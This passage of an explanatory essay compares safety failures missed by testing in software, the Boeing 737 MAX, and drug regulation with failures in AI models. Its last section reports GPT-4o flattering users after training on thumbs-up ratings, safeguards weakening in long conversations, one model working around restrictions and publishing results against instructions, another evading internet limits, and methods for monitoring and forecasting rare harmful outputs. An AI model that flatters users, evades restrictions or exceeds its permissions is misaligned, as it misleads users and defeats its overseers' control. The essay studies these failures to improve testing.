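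The students made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when the computer rounds. More than one, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Similar teaching does not explain this, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also made several of the shared mistakes.

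Their counts also show how much voting would have helped. A single program failed on an average of 702 inputs per million. In a randomly chosen group of three, at least two failed together on about 37 per million, so a majority vote would have been roughly 19 times as reliable as one program. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 1 per million, making the vote more than 600 times as reliable. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the risk more than thirtyfold.

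Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend beyond the one small problem they had tested. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The method had gone out of fashion partly because extra versions were expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models can write programs cheaply, but making versions cheaper does not stop them from sharing mistakes.

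### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The fullest public account of the aircraft's development is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

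The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

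| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot takes over 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" |
| June 2013 | Boeing staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid more certification work and pilot training |
| December 2015 | A Boeing employee who represents the FAA asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of one sensor |
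| March 2016 | Boeing managers approve a more powerful MCAS for low speeds, and hours later the FAA agrees to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2016 | An FAA representative at Boeing raises concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft |

The redesign let MCAS move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, according to the Indonesian accident investigators. The FAA officials who approved the change to the manual did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. They were relying on an out-of-date description, the kind of failure an investigator using Leveson's theory would look for.

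Boeing counted on the pilots to stop an unwanted activation of MCAS, and federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. But the sensor and the pilots were not independent layers, because the false reading that activated MCAS also shook the control column and set off speed and altitude warnings. The pilots had to diagnose the problem amid several misleading alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had activated MCAS without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore did not face these alarms, although a more realistic test would have been easy to arrange.

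Another alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It did not work on most MAX aircraft, and Boeing kept delivering the planes after learning this.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same failure on another flight. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not the use of those switches, so the next crew did not know what had saved the flight. In Reason's terms, the captain's omission was an active failure, and the missing manual entry and the broken alert were latent conditions.

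The defect was no longer latent after the Lion Air crash. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive warning pilots that a false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly, and telling them to use the stabiliser trim cutout switches. The directive did not name MCAS. The next month an FAA analysis found that more fatal crashes were likely over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

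That decision had some basis, since the switches had saved the earlier Lion Air flight. But it relied on the pilots again, even though one crew had already failed to cope. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Perrow's theory fits these accidents less well, because the failure of a single sensor was foreseeable and someone at Boeing had asked about it. Vaughan's account of honest people following procedures is also incomplete, because Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had been deceptive about MCAS with the FAA group responsible for pilot training.

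### Hindsight and conditions that are always present

The table of warnings above was compiled with hindsight. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records and knew what to look for. A similar search of a safe aircraft's records would probably also turn up worried emails and disappointing test results. The simulator result is harder to excuse, because the test pilot had already judged the outcome catastrophic.

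Latent conditions can also be poor warnings, because they may be nearly as common where no disaster follows. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who represented the FAA, 39% of those who replied said they perceived undue pressure. The value of that figure as a warning depends on how many people say the same in companies whose aircraft do not crash. Suppose that 90% of projects that end in disaster were under severe schedule pressure, and so were 80% of those that didn't. If one project in 1,000 ends in disaster, learning that a project is under such pressure raises the estimated risk only to about 1.1 in 1,000. An inspector could find such pressure in most projects and still have little idea where to intervene.

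Critics have also complained that Reason's model doesn't define the holes or explain why they line up, so nobody can use it to predict an accident. In a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, Reason, Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès largely accepted this. They defended the model as a simple way to explain accidents and thought people had expected too much of it. In the 1990s, Reason himself had worried that investigators were going too far in their search for remote causes, which are often present in many organisations and beyond any manager's control.

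Leveson objects that Reason's model treats an accident as a row of dominoes, in which each failure causes the next. Hopkins replies that this is a misreading, because in the model, when one barrier fails, the next normally holds. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient. Sidney Dekker, another safety theorist, objects that the model belongs to a Newtonian view in which large effects need large causes, whereas disasters can grow out of ordinary work. Hopkins answers that Newton's third law is about forces and doesn't imply that large effects need large causes. He seems to be right on both points, though he was writing in a volume in Reason's honour.

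His defence against the charge of weak prediction is less complete. He argues that preventing accidents does not require predicting them. Investigators can ask which failures an accident depended on and concentrate on those that somebody could have controlled. This works well when they have a close comparison, such as the two Lion Air flights with the same fault and different outcomes. But an organisation with a new product has no accident to work back from, and has to decide which of its many weaknesses deserve money and attention.

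Vaughan's theory has arguably passed a test. Seven years after her book, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier flights for which there were pictures, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. This was much like the pattern she had described in the same organisation. However, neither Vaughan nor anyone else had used the theory beforehand to single out the foam from the many other anomalies NASA had accepted.

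## Drug laws and safety monitoring introduced after the disasters

Legislators and regulators have usually tightened drug safety rules after a disaster, aiming them at the defect that had just caused harm. Some would have caught that defect before the drug was sold, while others could only have shortened the time it went unnoticed.

| Reform | What prompted it | Would it have caught the defect? |
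|---|---|---|
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | The solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes |
| US Drug Amendments, 1962 | Thalidomide | Only if regulators also chose the right animal tests |
| Britain's Yellow Card scheme, 1964 | Thalidomide | Not before sale, but perhaps sooner afterwards |
| European Directive 65/65/EEC, 1965 | Thalidomide, and barriers to trade | Doubtful |
| ICH guideline E14, 2005 | Terfenadine and similar drugs | Yes, if the company tested high exposures |
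| US FDA Amendments Act, 2007 | Rofecoxib | Probably sooner, if the FDA had used its powers |
| EU pharmacovigilance law, 2010 | Slow responses to several drugs | Probably sooner |

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, worked well as a tablet or powder. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid, and its chief chemist found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys, and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

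The company had made 240 gallons. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for it, and with local officials they recovered all but about six gallons. American law allowed companies to sell untested and even poisonous drugs, so the FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to recover it.

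A bill to replace that law had been stuck in Congress for five years. After the deaths, Congress strengthened and passed it, and from June 1938 a manufacturer had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, according to the FDA's *Part II*. This requirement would have stopped the elixir. Ballentine says that a few simple animal tests would have shown the danger, and that medical journals had already reported possible kidney damage from the solvent. The harm was also very common. Geiling and Cannon, who investigated the deaths, counted 353 patients who had taken the elixir, of whom 105 died. At that rate, a group of ten patients would have had a 97% chance of including at least one who died.

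The Act did not specify which tests a company had to run, and it let the company start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. A dangerous drug could therefore reach the market if the reviewer did not suspect a problem.

### The 1962 amendments and proof of efficacy

Thalidomide caused its damage because nobody had tested it in pregnancy, but the best-known part of the law that followed requires companies to prove that their drugs work. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains that Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 because he thought drugs cost patients too much and advertisements misled them. After the thalidomide disaster became news, he added safety provisions drafted by the FDA, and both houses passed the bill unanimously.

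The US *Drug Amendments of 1962* required companies to provide "substantial evidence" of a drug's effect from adequate and well-controlled investigations. This would not have kept thalidomide off the market as a sedative, because the drug put people to sleep. The safety provisions were more relevant. Companies now needed the FDA's approval to sell a drug, whereas before they only had to wait 60 days, and the FDA had to refuse if it had too little information to judge safety. Regulators could demand animal results before a company tested a drug on people. They could also require doctors who received trial drugs to agree to supervise the patients themselves and not pass the drugs on, which would have restrained the programme in which Merrell gave thalidomide to over 1,000 doctors. Doctors had to obtain patients' consent, except when they judged this impractical or against the patient's interests.

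However, the law did not mention tests on pregnant animals. It required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", and a company might have met that standard by testing only on rats. The FDA addressed this omission in 1966 by issuing guidelines for reproductive studies.

Requiring proof of efficacy can protect patients from undiscovered harms, because a drug that does not work is not worth any risk. After Dieckmann's trial, a regulator applying this standard could have ended the use of DES against miscarriage without knowing anything about cancer. Efficacy trials also usually have a comparison group, which is how APPROVe revealed rofecoxib's effect on the heart.

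Congress also planned for defects that would appear only after approval. Companies had to record experience with their drugs and report it to the FDA. The agency could withdraw an approval if later evidence, including results from new kinds of tests, undermined the case for safety.

### Reproductive tests and trials in pregnancy

The current international standard for animal tests of reproductive harm is ICH guideline S5(R3), adopted in 2020. For most drugs, companies dose pregnant animals of two species, usually rats and rabbits, while the organs are forming, then examine the fetuses. Tests on rabbits would very probably have revealed thalidomide's effect on limbs. For antibodies and other drugs that act only on the proteins of people and closely related animals, companies may need to use monkeys. The guideline also allows some tests on cells or embryos outside the body to replace animal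 studies, if the company shows that the tests detect drugs already known to cause malformations.

Thalidomide also made companies and regulators reluctant to include pregnant women in trials. In 1977 the FDA advised companies to keep most women who could become pregnant out of early trials, and it reversed that advice only in 1993. Excluding them protects fetuses during trials, but women still become pregnant while taking approved drugs, and some have illnesses that they cannot safely leave untreated, so their doctors have to prescribe with little evidence of how the drugs affect pregnancy.

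ICH released a draft guideline, E21, for consultation in May 2025. It encourages companies to plan early for research in pregnancy and breastfeeding, to enrol pregnant women once animal tests and other evidence justify it, and to follow their babies. Such trials could quickly reveal a drug as harmful as thalidomide, but smaller increases in risk would be hard to detect because about 3% of babies have a major birth defect anyway. Researchers would need about 750 pregnancies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that doubled this rate to 6%, so registries that follow pregnant women after a drug is approved would still be necessary.

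### Europe's first drug directive

The European Economic Community's *Council Directive 65/65/EEC* (1965) barred companies from selling a medicine in any member state until that state had authorised it. Applicants had to submit the results of toxicological tests and clinical trials, or published research if the ingredients were already well established. The preamble, which does not mention thalidomide, gives public health as the primary purpose but discusses obstacles to trade at greater length.

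The directive might not have stopped thalidomide. Authorities had to refuse a medicine if it proved "harmful in the normal conditions of use" or if the applicant had not sufficiently substantiated its efficacy, but the wording did not clearly require the applicant to prove safety. American law was stricter because missing evidence of safety was itself a reason to refuse a drug, and Frances Kelsey had delayed thalidomide on that ground. A European official with the same doubts could have refused an incomplete application, but Grünenthal could have submitted its rodent tests and early trials to complete its application.

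Member states also took time to act. West Germany did not require full proof of safety and efficacy before sale until its 1976 law took effect in 1978. The 1965 directive let authorities revoke an approval when a medicine proved harmful, but created no system for collecting reports of harm.

### The Yellow Card scheme

Britain started such a system in May 1964. Sir Derrick Dunlop, who chaired the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor in the country asking them to promptly report "any untoward condition" that a drug might have caused. Doctors did not have to prove that the drug was the cause, and he promised that nobody would use the reports to discipline them. They sent their reports on yellow cards, and the committee was soon receiving up to 100 a week.

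Such a scheme could not have prevented the first thalidomide injuries, but it might have collected reports of nerve damage before Florence published his letter in December 1960. To report a birth defect, a doctor would have had to connect it with a tablet the mother had taken eight months earlier. Even an immediate withdrawal would not have helped babies whose mothers had already taken the drug.

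TSO's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004) credits the scheme with identifying several serious problems, including seizures with bupropion and liver damage from the herbal remedy kava. The company that sold the antipsychotic sertindole withdrew it in 1998 after reports of sudden cardiac deaths, but the drug returned in 2002 with stronger warnings. Regulators sometimes have to act on reports before they know how large the risk is.

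The reports cannot show how often a reaction occurs, because nobody knows how many people took the drug or how many reactions went unreported. The British government estimated that regulators heard of about 10% of adverse reactions (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1980). Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of studies in 12 countries found that a median of 94% went unreported.

### How a reporting ratio finds a signal

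Regulators look for a signal, meaning evidence of a possible new harm that deserves investigation. They read serious reports individually and ask, for example, whether the illness began after the patient took the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, and whether it returned when the patient started again. Once they have many thousands of reports, they also use statistics to decide which to examine first.

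One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a database contains 100,000 reports, 500 of them about drug X.

| | Liver failure | All other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |

Liver failure makes up 4% of the reports for drug X (20 ÷ 500) and 1% of those for other drugs (995 ÷ 99,500), a ratio of 4. In 2001 Evans, Waller and Davis proposed investigating a possible side effect when this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, is at least 4. Drug X meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared value of about 45.

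The ratio compares the mix of reports, so it can change when doctors' reporting habits change. It does not mean that drug X quadruples the risk of liver failure.

| What happens | Drug X: liver failure, of all reports | Other drugs: liver failure, of all reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 20 of 500 | 995 of 99,500 | 4.0 |
| Doctors report half as many of all reactions | 10 of 250 | 498 of 49,750 | 4.0 |
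| News of liver failure on drug X triples reports of it | 60 of 540 | 995 of 99,500 | 11.1 |
| News about headaches on drug X adds 1,500 reports | 20 of 2,000 | 995 of 99,500 | 1.0 |
| News about another drug adds 3,000 liver failure reports | 20 of 500 | 3,995 of 102,500 | 1.0 |

If doctors under-report everything equally, the ratio stays the same, but it takes longer to reach three cases. Uneven reporting is more serious because publicity can make a signal look much stronger than it is, or hide a real one completely. TSO reports that British doctors sent in more cards after the heart drug practolol left the market in the 1970s, and again during a meningitis vaccination campaign in 2000.

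Reporting ratios work best for unusual illnesses. If a drug doubles the risk of heart attacks, as rofecoxib did in the APPROVe trial, its ratio may be no higher than 2 even with perfect reporting. In practice the ratio could easily be lower, because doctors seldom report heart attacks as drug reactions.

### Heart rhythm tests under ICH E14

At least four drugs, including terfenadine, left the market between 1997 and 2001 because they could cause torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, according to *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*. Even with the drugs that regulators removed, it often affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 users, so a normal trial will rarely include a case. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), known as E14, therefore calls for measuring the QT interval, which such drugs generally lengthen even in a small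 group of volunteers.

Under E14, companies normally run a "thorough QT study" early in development. Volunteers receive the drug, a placebo, or a comparison drug known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the study fails to detect the comparison drug's effect, a finding that the new drug is safe means little. The new drug passes if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds.

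Terfenadine might have passed this test at its normal dose. Suppose 40 volunteers took both terfenadine and a placebo, and the difference between their two readings had a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. The upper limit would be 2.6 milliseconds (1.645 × 10 ÷ √40) above the measured average. Terfenadine's normal effect is about 6 milliseconds, so it would pass with an upper limit of about 8.6 milliseconds. But E14 also recommends testing well above normal exposure, or blocking as fully as possible the enzymes that remove the drug. Terfenadine would have failed under those conditions, as the results from Honig's six volunteers showed.

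*25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* reports that no new drug was withdrawn for this kind of heart effect from 2005 until at least 2021. E14 is probably only part of the reason, since companies also began testing chemicals in the laboratory for their effect on the hERG channel. *25 years of applying the 3Rs principles in safety pharmacology* says that this screening effectively eliminated the risk of approving such drugs, but also flagged harmless ones. Verapamil, for example, strongly blocks hERG without causing the dangerous rhythm, because its effects on other channels compensate. *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues* acknowledges that companies sometimes abandoned drugs unnecessarily. Regulators have since updated their advice to make better use of laboratory evidence, and *Translational Models and Tools to Reduce Clinical Trials* (Strauss, Wu and colleagues,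 2021) describes methods that could spare companies some of the human studies.

### The 2007 Act and Sentinel

After rofecoxib was withdrawn, critics asked why the FDA had not made Merck run a trial to measure its heart attack risk. For most drugs already on sale, the FDA could ask for a trial but not order one. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 let the agency order new studies and label changes when safety information emerged after approval. The Act also expanded the public registration of trials and required companies to post many of the results.

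With these powers, the FDA could have ordered a placebo-controlled trial after VIGOR linked rofecoxib to heart attacks in 2000. Published results from the Alzheimer's trials might also have exposed the excess deaths sooner. Neither was certain, because officials would still have had to decide that the evidence justified a trial, and the trial would have taken time. The FDA did use the Act to require a heart study of propoxyphene, a painkiller on sale since 1957. The study found that ordinary doses disturbed the heart's electrical activity, and American sales ended in 2010.

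The Act also required the FDA to build a system for searching health records, with a target of 100 million people by 2012. In the resulting system, Sentinel, insurers and health care organisations keep their own records but arrange them in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and they run it on their own computers and return summary results. Unlike a collection of doctors' reports, these records show how many people took a drug and how many became ill without taking it.

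This makes common harms much easier to study. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises the rate by 23%, as the Kaiser Permanente study estimated for standard doses of rofecoxib. Researchers would need to follow about 33,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the linked records included 100,000 users, researchers would have enough data in about four months. But the two groups must otherwise have similar risks. If doctors give a new drug to sicker patients, the comparison will be biased, and adding more records will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

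The blood thinner dabigatran shows both the value and the limits of such records. After the FDA approved it in 2010, doctors sent the agency many reports of serious bleeding, but they may have been more likely to report bleeding with a new drug than with warfarin, which had been in use for decades. An early analysis in Sentinel's pilot programme found less bleeding among new users of dabigatran than among those of warfarin, but it did not fully adjust for differences between the patients. A later FDA study of about 134,000 older patients adjusted for many of these differences. It found 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and gut on dabigatran than on warfarin, but much less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths.

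Sentinel would be less useful for detecting a harm like the one DES caused. Americans often change insurers, so few records cover a patient for 20 years, and fewer still link a woman's prescriptions to her adult daughter's illness.

### The EU law of 2010

The European Union revised its drug monitoring rules in 2010, and most of the changes applied from July 2012. Rofecoxib had raised doubts about the existing system, and the European Commission estimated that adverse reactions killed 197,000 people a year in the EU, but no single defect prompted the changes. The law created a committee to assess drug risks across the EU, let regulators require further studies after approval, and gave patients in every member state the right to report reactions directly. It also widened the definition of an adverse reaction to include harm from medication errors and unapproved uses. That definition would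 clearly cover injuries to patients who took cerivastatin with gemfibrozil against the label's advice.

Benfluorex, a French diabetes drug, revealed another weakness while legislators were considering the changes. It damaged heart valves, as had fenfluramine, a chemically related drug withdrawn in 1997. Benfluorex's maker withdrew it from Spain and Italy several years before France stopped sales in 2009, but said it had done so for commercial reasons. A 2012 amendment therefore required companies to tell regulators why they were withdrawing a drug. A shared committee would probably have compared the evidence sooner if national regulators had passed it on.

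### How often problems appear after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had faced at least one serious safety action. The 123 actions comprised 3 withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and 59 safety announcements. The median time from approval to a drug's first action was 4.2 years.

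Most of the drugs stayed on sale because their benefits still seemed to outweigh their risks, so these figures do not mean that a third of the approvals were mistakes. An announcement may also concern a harm that the drug did not cause, and a high count can reflect good monitoring. But the delay shows how long patients may take a drug before regulators recognise an important risk. Safety actions were about twice as common both for drugs approved close to the FDA's decision deadline and for drugs approved early on indirect evidence of benefit. Those drugs may have differed in other ways, so the study does not prove that haste caused the problems.

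### Did the 1962 law delay useful drugs?

Stricter testing can also harm patients, because some may die while waiting for a drug that would have helped them. The economist Sam Peltzman argued this in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which found that new drug introductions in the United States fell from roughly 40 a year before the 1962 amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. His statistical model, based on the market before 1962, predicted no such fall. He also argued that few of the drugs sold before 1962 had been ineffective, so patients gained little from the new requirement. He estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a tax of 5 to 10% on their drug purchases.

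Part of his argument is hard to dispute. The 1938 Act already let Kelsey hold back thalidomide, so the fact that the United States avoided most of that disaster was no evidence for requiring proof of efficacy. Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public can identify the victims of a bad approval but not the people who died for lack of an unapproved drug.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that many of the missing drugs may have been minor variations on existing ones. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law therefore caused much of the American decline, though the law may explain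 why it was steeper than Britain's. The comparison is imperfect because Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide.

Peltzman's claim about ineffective drugs looks weaker. From 1938, the FDA had approved drugs on evidence of safety alone, and the 1962 law made it review whether those drugs worked. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective for their claimed uses. Some of them may still have helped some patients, but a large number had been sold without good evidence that they worked.

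The dispute over practolol shows how difficult the balance can be. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who criticised the slow arrival of new drugs in America, estimated that practolol could save 10,000 American lives a year by preventing deaths after heart attacks. British doctors had been able to prescribe it since 1970, but by 1975 they had found that it could damage the eyes, skin and lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. If Wardell's estimate was even roughly right, approving practolol would have saved far more Americans than it injured. Other beta blockers could also prevent deaths after heart attacks without causing these injuries, so the best decision would have been to approve one of those quickly, but in 1970 no regulator had the evidence to choose between them.

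## AI failures that pre-release evaluations missed

AI developers can withdraw a faulty product much faster than drug companies can. The FDA typically took years to act on a new drug's risks. OpenAI began withdrawing a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, four days after starting its release. But a quick repair depends on somebody noticing the failure, and some AI failures are much harder to notice than that one.

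### GPT-4o's excessive agreement

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update in April 2025 that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from just trying to please people. The updated model showed what researchers call sycophancy, in that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

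OpenAI tested the combined update, whereas nobody had tested terfenadine with ketoconazole before patients took them together. The model generally did well on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and overall usefulness. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests that could decide a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk.

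The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had trained the updated model to earn them. If people tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will become more agreeable and do well in a trial that counts the same ratings. Training and testing therefore shared a weakness, as software teams do when they all work from the same faulty specification.

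Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were good, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI did not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how strong the warning was. Still, a few dozen prompts from users who were plainly mistaken would probably have been enough to show whether the new model agreed with them more often than the old one did.

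The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, users' reactions and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI reduced the harm by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI noticed the failure quickly because it was common and users could see it. A more gradual release might not have helped, because OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group of users and misread their approval.

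OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when user ratings were good.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted in his death after months of conversations. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025), a spokesperson said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in "common, short exchanges" and could become less reliable in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training might degrade. OpenAI said it had learned this over time.

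A long conversation is riskier than a short one even if the safeguards never weaken, because it contains more replies. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful throughout a conversation. A conversation with 200 replies then has a 2% chance of containing at least one harmful reply, which testers could calculate from short conversations alone. Now suppose the rate rises to one in 500 after the first 100 replies. The chance becomes 19%, but testers who stopped before the hundredth reply would still estimate the rate at one in 10,000. Similarly, software that leaks memory can pass a short test.

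Starting a new conversation doesn't necessarily remove the danger, since a request may look harmless unless the model knows what the user said the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to address risks both within and across conversations. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier warning signs and added "safety summaries", short notes that carry information about a serious risk into later conversations for a limited time.

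In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. These gains are large, but OpenAI designed the tests itself and gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The changes also concern risks that become clear gradually, so the results do not show whether other safeguards still weaken in long conversations. OpenAI published the results almost nine months after its statement to Gizmodo and called the problem a long-term challenge.

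### A model that kept trying

OpenAI has also built models that work for hours or days without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that the company gave to a limited number of its staff. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it and sometimes found one. Some of its actions seemed acceptable individually but together produced a result that nobody would have approved.

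OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. A test designed for models that give up after a few minutes may give a more persistent model no opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem by monitoring the model, and the company paused access to it. In one case the model had published its results outside the company against instructions. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people had already seen and used the method.

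OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a replayed model does not always repeat what it did before. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before its July 2026 report. It cites the episode in support of iterative deployment, which remains disputed.

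Monitoring does not always stop a model quickly. On 20 September 2026, another internal model got around a restriction on its internet access during training. A monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A delay of that length matters more for software that can take many actions a minute than for a drug with a slow side effect.

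### One conversation in ten million

Sycophancy was common enough to show up within a weekend. A model might also do something much worse, but only once in 10 million conversations. The chance that 100,000 test conversations include at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 = 1%.

If people then have a billion conversations with the model, about 100 of them will contain the behaviour.

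| Test conversations | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 95% |

Whether 100 cases are tolerable depends on what the model does in them. That many rude replies would hardly matter, but even one reply that helped somebody make a weapon might be too many.

Larger tests also need a way to recognise the behaviour. No person can read 10 million conversations, so developers use another model to grade them. If the grader wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless conversations, it will produce about 100 false alarms for each real case. Staff could check 100 conversations by hand, but they would have to take each one seriously, even when it resembles false alarms they have already dismissed.

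### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Testers can learn more from a query by sending it many times, because language models choose their words partly at random. The same query might produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise fairly regularly as the number of queries grows, so a test of 1,000 queries can help predict how likely the most dangerous query among 100,000 is to produce that behaviour.

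The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which increases as p increases. Let S(ψ) be the fraction of queries that score at least ψ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this fraction falls roughly in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. In a sample of n queries, the highest score should be near the level that only one query in n reaches. Setting S equal to 1/n gives

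ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) converts the answer back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose the riskiest query in a test of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the tenth riskiest has a probability of 0.01%. Then one query in 1,000 reaches a score of −1.93, and one in 100 reaches −2.22. The line through those two points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. For the riskiest of 100,000 queries, the formula gives a score of about −1.36, or a probability of about 2%.

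| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2% (forecast) |

An ordinary test with one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing. But according to the forecast, a sample of 100,000 queries will probably include one that works about once in every 50 attempts, and someone who found it could keep sending it until it worked.

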